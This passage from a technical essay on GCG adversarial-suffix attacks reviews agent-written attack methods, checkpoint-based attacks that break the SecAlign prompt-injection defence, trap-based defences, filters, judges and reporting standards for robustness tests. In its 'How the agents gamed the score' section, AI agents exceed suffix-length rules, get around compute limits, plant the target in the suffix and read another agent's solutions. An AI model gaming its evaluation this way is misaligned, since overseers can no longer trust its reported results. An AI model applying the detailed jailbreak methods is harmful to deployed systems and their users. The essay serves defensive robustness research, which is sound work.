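The lowest losses in *Claudini* came from methods that an AI agent wrote. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding tool, started with the code and results of all 33 published methods. In each round it read the results so far, wrote a new search method, ran it on a few training targets and checked the loss. It did this 100 times, first against Qwen, then Llama 2, then Gemma-7B.

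Its sixth experiment beat the best result Optuna had found in 100 trials on any method. Two of its methods reached a mean loss of 1.85 on new targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. Losses were among the lowest on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the two models it had never worked on.

The winning design was mostly ADC combined with the gradient scaling from I-GCG (Li et al.). A language model passes information forward through the computations in each layer and along a direct path that skips them. The scaling weakens the part of the gradient that comes back through the layers' computations, so the direct path has more influence. Li et al. had used this scaling to rank token swaps, and the agent applied a milder version to ADC's continuous weights.

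Kimi K2.6, an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model, independently found the same combination. Both agents also cut ADC's number of parallel starts from 16, one to 6 and the other to 8, which leaves more computation for each start.

ADC ranked below GCG before tuning and got worse when tuned with Optuna, yet it became the basis of the best methods. A method's overall rank is evidently a poor guide to which of its parts are worth keeping.

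Most of the agent's versions changed only settings. Its few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a stalled search, such as replacing some tokens at random after a long period without progress. The agent did much worse without the library of earlier methods. Starting from GCG alone but with internet access, Claude reached a training loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the library. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it.

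The gains also varied by model. On Qwen, one of the two best methods lowered the loss to 0.27, which gives a ten-token target a probability of about 7%. On Llama 2, the two methods reached losses of 4.17 and 4.49, no better than untuned GCG at 4.15 and clearly worse than tuned GCG. The agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on Llama 2.

The methods carried over to a realistic task. *Claudini* tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it reads, by trying to make it reply with the single word "Hacked". The best agent-written methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, and the best tuned method in 82%. However, the search didn't check whether its suffixes survive conversion to text and back, so some might work only as token sequences.

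### How the agents gamed the score

The agents sometimes lowered the loss without improving the search. In a separate run against a safety classifier, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds to find a lucky one, and got around the limit on computation by starting each search from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell to 0.028, but the suffixes did poorly on new requests.

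Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 put the target itself into the starting suffix, which was possible because the suffix had 15 tokens and the target only ten. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, compared with 0.26 for Claude's best method on the same model. The researchers considered the trick valid but unhelpful, since they wanted better search methods, and told the agent to stop using it.

Using copies of the target also accounted for much of the success of Hayase and colleagues' attack. It helped less in the Meta-SecAlign test, where the version that used copies did worse than the best tuned method.

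In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was using the same computers, read that agent's solutions and began to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. None of these cases affects the 1.85 result, which was measured on new targets under a fixed budget, but they show why a loss that an agent reports on its own training targets isn't enough.

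### One long run or many short ones?

A search can also divide the same number of updates among several runs, without changing how each update works. GCG normally makes all 500 updates in one run. *Breadth Beats Depth* introduces BOSS, which makes ten separate runs of 30 updates, then continues the four most promising suffixes for another 50 updates each. The total is still 500 (300 + 200), but no suffix gets more than 80.

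Splitting the budget into several short GCG runs and keeping the best result can work better than one long run because final losses vary by chance. If the final losses of ten runs follow a normal distribution, the lowest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Short runs are worthwhile if this gain is larger than the further drop in loss that each run misses by stopping early.

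*Breadth Beats Depth* tested the idea on Llama-2-7B-Chat by searching for one suffix that works on 20 HarmBench requests at once, with 128 candidates per step. On 200 test requests, success on that model rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, averaged over three seeds and judged by a classifier. Average success on seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. In both versions the prompt also told the model how to begin its reply, so the rates aren't comparable with those for a suffix alone.

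Part of the gain came from a new way of choosing suffixes. BOSS first keeps the suffixes that bring the most requests below a set loss, then ranks them by a mixture of the average loss and the loss on the hardest half of the requests. This stops a suffix from being chosen just because it does very well on easy requests. Success was 55.0% when BOSS used this rule only to choose the four suffixes to continue, and 65.2% when it used the rule only for the final choice.

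The paper doesn't report results for ten short runs using the ordinary average loss at both stages, so it's unclear how much starting several runs helps without the new rule. Its best evidence that more runs help comes from varying the number of starting runs while keeping the total at 500 updates. Ten often worked best, and multiple runs generally beat a single one.

Two problems make these results less reliable. First, BOSS cut the search time for GCG from 471 minutes to 195, although both versions made 500 updates with the same number of candidates. The researchers attribute the saving to the division into stages, but dividing the updates doesn't reduce their number, and the experiments ran on a single graphics card. The two versions may therefore not have done the same amount of computation. Second, the table for suffixes found on a different model, Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, is unfinished. According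 to its caption, all the standard deviations are placeholders still to be filled in. The 78.7% comes from another table, but an error like this is a reason to doubt how carefully the researchers checked the rest.

The experiments in *Claudini* instead favor a single run over several restarts. The agent's first design used several restarts and had a loss of 5.24 on Qwen. A simpler version with a single run had a loss of 4.15, though it also dropped some other features. The tasks may explain the difference. A few dozen updates can be enough to find a suffix that makes a model agree to many requests, so it helps to try several times and keep the best result. With ten random tokens as the target, every run is still far from success after 30 updates, and splitting the budget leaves none of them enough updates to succeed.

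## When does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

A failed GCG run shows only that one search, with one budget and one loss, didn't find a working string. There may be no such string, the search may have been too small, or the loss may have steered it toward strings that don't work. In most of the tests below, models that had resisted GCG failed when researchers searched for longer, started from a better suffix or used another kind of attack. A failed run is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the same search usually finds strings that the testers know to exist.

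### How much a failure should count

If a longer or wider run of the same search succeeds, the first run was too small. If extra computation changes little but a different starting suffix or loss leads to success, the problem was the original suffix or loss. A search can fail this way at the start, when no single token swap makes the target much more likely, or near the end, when the model writes the affirmative opening but doesn't carry out the request.

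No experiment can confirm that no adversarial string exists, because testers would see the same failures if a better attack existed and nobody had tried it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testers can't prove a defence is robust and can only try hard to break it and fail.

Occasionally a system's design makes a successful attack impossible, and no search is needed to show it. Kim and colleagues, whose models had to avoid the word "purple", note that a program could instead reject any reply that contains the word, so no suffix could get it through. This works only when a simple rule defines the forbidden output.

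In all other cases, the weight of a failure depends on the search's detection rate, meaning the share of existing strings that it finds. If p is the probability that a string exists and s is the detection rate, the probability that a string exists after a failed run is

$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

Carlini and colleagues measured a detection rate in 2023, when the ARCA search solved 11.1% of GPT-2 test cases with known solutions. If a tester starts out thinking an adversarial string is as likely to exist as not, a failed search with that detection rate lowers the probability from 50% to 47%. A failed search with a 90% detection rate would lower it to 9%. Ten independent runs at 11.1% would together find 69% of the strings, but runs of the same method aren't fully independent, because they tend to fail on the same cases.

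### Searches that were too small

Kim and colleagues trained three models to avoid the word "purple", which they chose because nobody can dispute whether a reply contains it. Their best training method made all three models avoid the word on every ordinary test question. With GCG suffixes added, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. Finding a suffix took an average of 12 hours on one A100 GPU. A 20-token suffix and 100 steps were enough to break the original Llama model, but a tester who had stopped there would probably have called the trained one robust.

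The researchers then trained the models further on examples of GCG suffixes and tested them on ten new suffixes. The models avoided the word almost every time. But GCG had found those ten suffixes on the earlier versions of the models, and stored attack strings are a poor test of a model that has since changed. When the researchers ran GCG on the retrained models, Llama avoided the word only 8.7% of the time and Vicuna 0%.

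The extra training also weakened the protection in French. Vicuna avoided the French word for purple in 99.6% of its replies to French questions after the first round of training, but in only 24.6% after the second, about the same as before either round.

Llama 2 was harder to break after the second round. With the chat template in place, GCG produced nothing better than odd capitalisations such as "pUrPle", even with 200 tokens, 3,000 steps and a hand-written starting text. Without the template, a 300-token suffix that started as exclamation marks broke the model in 1,000 steps. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the template, but a chat user can't. The model therefore still resisted the attack under a chat user's conditions, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

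Researchers disagree about whether a defence makes a model robust if it only increases the computation an attack needs. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* proposes judging defences against an attacker limited to 513,000 model evaluations, the number used in a standard GCG run on two models. It argues that GCG already needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image models, so a defence that greatly increases this requirement has real value. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the way that cryptography is.

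I find the second view more convincing when one string works on many requests, as the suffixes for "purple" did. The attacker then runs the search once and can reuse the string with almost no extra compute. A search that takes a lot of compute offers better protection when every request needs its own suffix.

Limited computation also makes it hard to interpret reports that larger models resist GCG. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, researchers attacked three open models on AdvBench requests, using 100 candidates per step and 200 steps:

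| Model | Success, judged by the absence of refusal phrases | Success, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% |

The researchers suggest that larger models have more complex loss landscapes, which makes good suffixes harder to find. Even if that is right, such suffixes may still exist. Each run tested 20,000 candidates, about 8% of the 256,000 in a standard run.

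The three models also come from different developers and differ in much more than size. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, which may make an affirmative opening a worse target. The success rate on this model rose from 4.0% to 12.3% when requests for harmful code replaced the AdvBench requests. In Fort's experiments on the Pythia models, a single adjustable input vector controlled more output tokens in larger models, which is also evidence against size as the explanation. A fairer test would attack models of several sizes from one family and raise the search budget for each until the success rate stopped rising.

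### Better starting points from training checkpoints

The clearest case of a misled search comes from SecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection. Its developers reported that GCG succeeded 0% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 1% of the time on Mistral 7B.

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested the defence with a method they call Checkpoint-GCG. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training. The method works as follows:

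1. Run GCG on the model as it was before the defensive training, until a suffix works.
2. Load the next checkpoint and run GCG again, starting from the suffix just found.
3. Repeat until the search reaches the finished model.

The researchers used about 100 checkpoints, chosen from the parts of training where the weights were changing most. In their harmless test, the model received a hidden instruction to print the word "Hacked", and the attack succeeded if the reply began with that word. The table gives success rates on 50 prompts per model.

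| Model with SecAlign | Plain GCG, 500 steps | Plain GCG, step limit matched to Checkpoint-GCG | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

On Llama 3, working suffixes exist for at least 44 of the 50 prompts, but plain GCG found them for only six. It therefore succeeded on at most 14% of the prompts that have a working suffix. At that rate, if we initially thought there was a 50% chance that a suffix exists for a prompt, a failed run would lower our estimate only to 46%.

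The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a plain run could stop early if its loss stalled. But other changes to the search helped little. On Llama 3, random restarts left the success rate at 6%, and starting from a suffix that had worked on another prompt raised it to 16%. Three options from *nanoGCG*, including a buffer of past strings and swaps at several positions, gave success rates between 2% and 16%.

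On the finished model, the usual starting suffix gives the target a probability close to zero, and plain GCG hardly raises it. The untrained model is easy to attack. Each checkpoint differs only slightly from the one before, so a suffix that works on one nearly works on the next, and a few token swaps usually repair it. Yang and colleagues also found that suffixes from successive checkpoints shifted more and more of the finished model's attention from the user's request to the hidden instruction, even though GCG had not yet been run on the finished model.

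An outside attacker doesn't normally have the checkpoints, but when both the original and the defended weights are public, anyone can build substitutes by averaging the two in different proportions. With 51 such mixtures of Llama 3 and its defended version, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts, in 1,205 steps on average. A universal suffix found with real checkpoints worked 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a related model that Meta released separately. Universal suffixes found on the defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on it.

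The method is most useful to developers, who already have the checkpoints. In a test on 20 prompts, the search took about 3,100 steps per prompt, or roughly two and a half hours on an A100. Using 64 checkpoints instead of 102 cut this by a third, and the attack still succeeded on every prompt.

Developers can also train on the suffixes they find. When Yang and colleagues did this, the success rate of a new Checkpoint-GCG attack on 20 other prompts fell from 100% to 50%. Training on suffixes from plain GCG lowered it only to 85%. The training and the test used the same hidden instruction, so the protection may not extend to other instructions.

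A mistake probably explains part of the original near-zero result. Yang and colleagues found that the developers' code computed the loss with one chat template and tested the suffix with another. This mismatch can greatly reduce the measured success rate. For StruQ, an earlier defence tested with the same code, the reported success rate of 500-step GCG on Mistral was 15%, compared with 88% in the replication.

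### A defence that sets traps for the search

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately misleads the search by fine-tuning the model so that suffixes containing certain rare tokens, the traps, get a lower attack loss than similar suffixes without them. The training also moves the traps towards the top of GCG's shortlists and teaches the model to give harmless replies when traps appear. An attacker should then either fail to find a working suffix or end up with one that the provider can detect by its traps.

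To see whether a bigger budget would defeat the defence, they ran GCG on a protected Qwen2.5-7B, with an attacker who knew all the traps:

| Steps | Average loss | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.07 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.95 | 0% |

One can reasonably argue that this result shows robustness. The attacker was well informed and never succeeded, even with four times as many steps. The defence also works against ordinary GCG. Across three models and 300 attempts, GCG made the unprotected models comply 106 times and the protected ones nine times.

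But the budget was small. Du and colleagues give GCG's search width as 64 in their standard set-up. If the budget test used the same width, it measured 256,000 candidates over 4,000 steps, as many as a standard run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each. The loss was also still falling, by about 0.12 with each doubling of the steps. Three points can't establish a trend, but they look more like slow progress than a lower limit.

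The loss figures also suggest that the attack failed for reasons other than robustness, so a working suffix may still exist. If the figures are sums over the target, as the formula in *TrapSuffix* implies, a loss of 0.95 gives the affirmative opening a probability of roughly 39%. The model would then often begin by agreeing but not comply, and a low loss would have been a poor guide to a successful attack. If the figures are averages per token, the model would almost never write the full opening, and the search had not finished.

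GCG scored zero against the protected Qwen model, but a different attack, JSAA, succeeded on 5 of 100 requests without leaving any traceable traps. JSAA makes random changes to a 100-token suffix. Its successes show that working strings exist for at least some requests.

The headline figures also need care, because Du and colleagues don't count an attack as successful if its suffix contains a trap. Across five attacks and three models, the protected models gave 124 harmful replies in 1,500 attempts, or about 8%. The researchers could trace 109 of these and left them out. They put the average success rate below 0.01%, but their own table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. Tracing may well be useful to a provider, but the user still receives the harmful reply. (The rule probably matters less in the budget test, since an attacker who avoids every trap leaves nothing to trace.)

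A warm start would be a stronger test. The protected model is a public model plus a small set of added weights, so an attacker who has both could mix them in different proportions, as in the attack on SecAlign. The two adaptive tests in *TrapSuffix* changed which tokens the attacker avoided and how long the search ran, but not where it started.

### Filters, paraphrasing and retokenisation

Some defences target the odd appearance of GCG strings without changing the model. A perplexity filter, for example, rejects a prompt whose tokens are too improbable on average. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, and the filter caught practically every GCG prompt on five models. A second version checks ten tokens at a time, so that ordinary text around a suffix can't hide it.

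The filters also reject harmless prompts. On a set of normal instructions, the first filter rejected about 6% on average and the second about 9%, with a rate of 16% on one model. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a 9% false alarm rate means rejecting about 90 harmless prompts for every attack caught. The researchers consider that untenable and suggest sending suspicious prompts to further checks instead of rejecting them.

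They also tried adding perplexity to GCG's loss to make the search favour less conspicuous suffixes. When the penalty was large enough for nearly all the suffixes to pass the first filter, the attack succeeded about as often as requests with no suffix. But this result depended heavily on the settings. At the same penalty, ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for 20-token ones. Chen and colleagues later got past such a filter on a different model almost every time, although the defence had looked promising in 2023.

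An attacker can also lower a prompt's average perplexity by adding plain text. When Kim and colleagues added enough to bring it below that of ordinary questions, the share of replies that avoided the word "purple" fell from 100% to between 0% and 24%. A filter that checks a few tokens at a time should still detect the suffix.

A paraphrasing defense uses another model to reword the prompt before the main model receives it. GCG suffixes depend on exact tokens, so they rarely survive rewording. In tests by Kim and colleagues, paraphrasing stopped nearly every ordinary GCG suffix. But when the attacker knew about the paraphraser and included instructions for it, the protected models avoided the forbidden word only 10% to 38% of the time. The paraphraser is also a language model, so an attacker can influence it in the same way as the main model. Rewording also requires an extra model call for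 every prompt and can lose details the user cared about.

Retokenisation keeps the text but splits it into different tokens, for example by breaking a common word into pieces. The model can usually still process the word correctly, but a suffix that relied on particular embeddings may stop working. The model will probably also perform worse on ordinary prompts, because familiar words are split in unfamiliar ways. An attacker who knows how the splitting works can include it in the search.

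All of these defences are less effective against readable attacks. A perplexity filter has little to detect in natural-sounding text, and the text's meaning can survive rewording or a different split into tokens. Thompson and Sklar's variant of GCG already favours natural-sounding text, and other attacks use ordinary prose from the start.

### Does another kind of attack succeed?

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, choosing an attack they expected to work well against each one. In their reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes prompts and is trained on their scores to propose better ones. In their search attack, another language model repeatedly rewrites a pool of prompts. Both attacks work directly with text. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most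 of the 12.

Nasr and colleagues regard gradient search over text as still unreliable and generally recommend other attack methods. Results against Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model to resist harmful requests, show how large the difference can be. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps against a Llama 3 8B model with this defence and, with one reply per request, got harmful replies to 2% of HarmBench requests. The reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on HarmBench against the same defence. The two studies used different judges, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

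Gradient search sometimes does almost as well as reinforcement learning. Against RPO, a defence that adds a protective prompt, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. The choice of attack seems to matter most for models whose developers trained them against GCG or something like it. Better searches over tokens can help even against these models. The agent-written methods in *Claudini* broke a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign in every test case.

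People found working attacks in scenarios where an automated search had failed. On a selected set of defended scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while participants in an online competition succeeded in 100%. This compares one program with the combined efforts of more than 500 people.

### Who judges, and how many replies?

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports success rates about 30 percentage points higher when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success than when GPT-4o judges the replies. The phrase test can also make a new method look better than it is. With T-GCG, a variant that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to avoid getting stuck, success on Llama 3.2 1B rose from 68.7% to 73.6% by the phrase test, but there was no clear change when GPT-4o judged the replies.

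A list of refusal phrases can also make a model look more robust than it is, if the attack uses the list to decide when to stop. *TrapSuffix* exploits this by training the model to give harmless replies without a refusal. The AutoDAN attack stops when the refusal phrases disappear, so it stopped too early, where a search with a better stopping rule would have continued. On two of the three protected models, every success it recorded was false, and on the third 96% were.

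Judges that assess meaning make mistakes too. Kim and colleagues applied the HarmBench classifier to Llama 2's answers in an ordinary reading test, and it labelled 64.3% of them harmful. Results also depend on the score required to count as a jailbreak. Du and colleagues count only the top score of 5, although their scale gives a 4 to replies that contain explicitly prohibited content. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, because a search that optimises for a judge's score can find answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful.

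Most tests also look at only one reply per suffix, usually the most probable one. Real users get sampled replies and can ask again. Beyer and colleagues ran 250 steps of GCG and compared one sampled reply with 50, counting a success if any reply was harmful:

| Model | One reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 11% |
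| Llama 2 7B, trained to refuse even after starting to comply | 4% | 52% |

Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 when a tester samples one reply per request, but less robust when the tester samples 50, because Gemma rarely gives harmful answers but gives them to more of the requests. Sampling the extra replies takes about as much computation as half a GCG step, so a tester has little reason to skip it.

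An attacker with a fixed budget should therefore search less and sample more. Beyer and colleagues found that sampling 100 to 200 replies matched the harm from a standard run with the least computation. Across the attacks they tested, sampling cut the computation needed by up to a factor of 100, or raised success by up to 37 percentage points for the same FLOPs. They also found that GCG works mostly by making refusals rarer. Among the replies that weren't refusals, the share that was seriously harmful hardly changed during the search.

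When an attack is tested by sampling many replies to each request, the results need to be compared with sampling without a suffix. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 replies to the plain request succeeded on 46% of requests, so GCG accounts only for the rise from 46% to 79%. Sampling more replies also makes a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, it has about a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless replies.

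### What a robustness report should state

A reader can't interpret a low success rate without knowing how hard the testers tried. A report on a GCG test should give at least the following:

- The search width (B), the shortlist length (k), the number of steps (T) and the starting suffix. "Batch size" alone is ambiguous.
- The lengths of the suffix and the target in tokens, and the kind of text in the target.
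- The total FLOPs, including restarts and failed runs.
- The number of requests and random seeds, with the spread between runs. Zero successes on 25 requests are compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, and zero on 300 with a rate of up to 1%, at 95% confidence.
- The judge and its threshold, the number of replies per suffix, and the success rate with no suffix.
- A retokenisation check on the whole conversation, not just the suffix. The search and the final test should also use the same chat template.
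- The result of the same search on an undefended model or on cases with known solutions, which gives some idea of its detection rate.

A report of a failed attack should also plot success rate against search budget instead of giving only the final rate. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the search was too small. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the search may be missing suffixes that work. Against Llama 3 with the SecAlign defense, thousands of extra steps raised plain GCG's success rate only from 6% to 12%, although at least 88% of the prompts had a working suffix.
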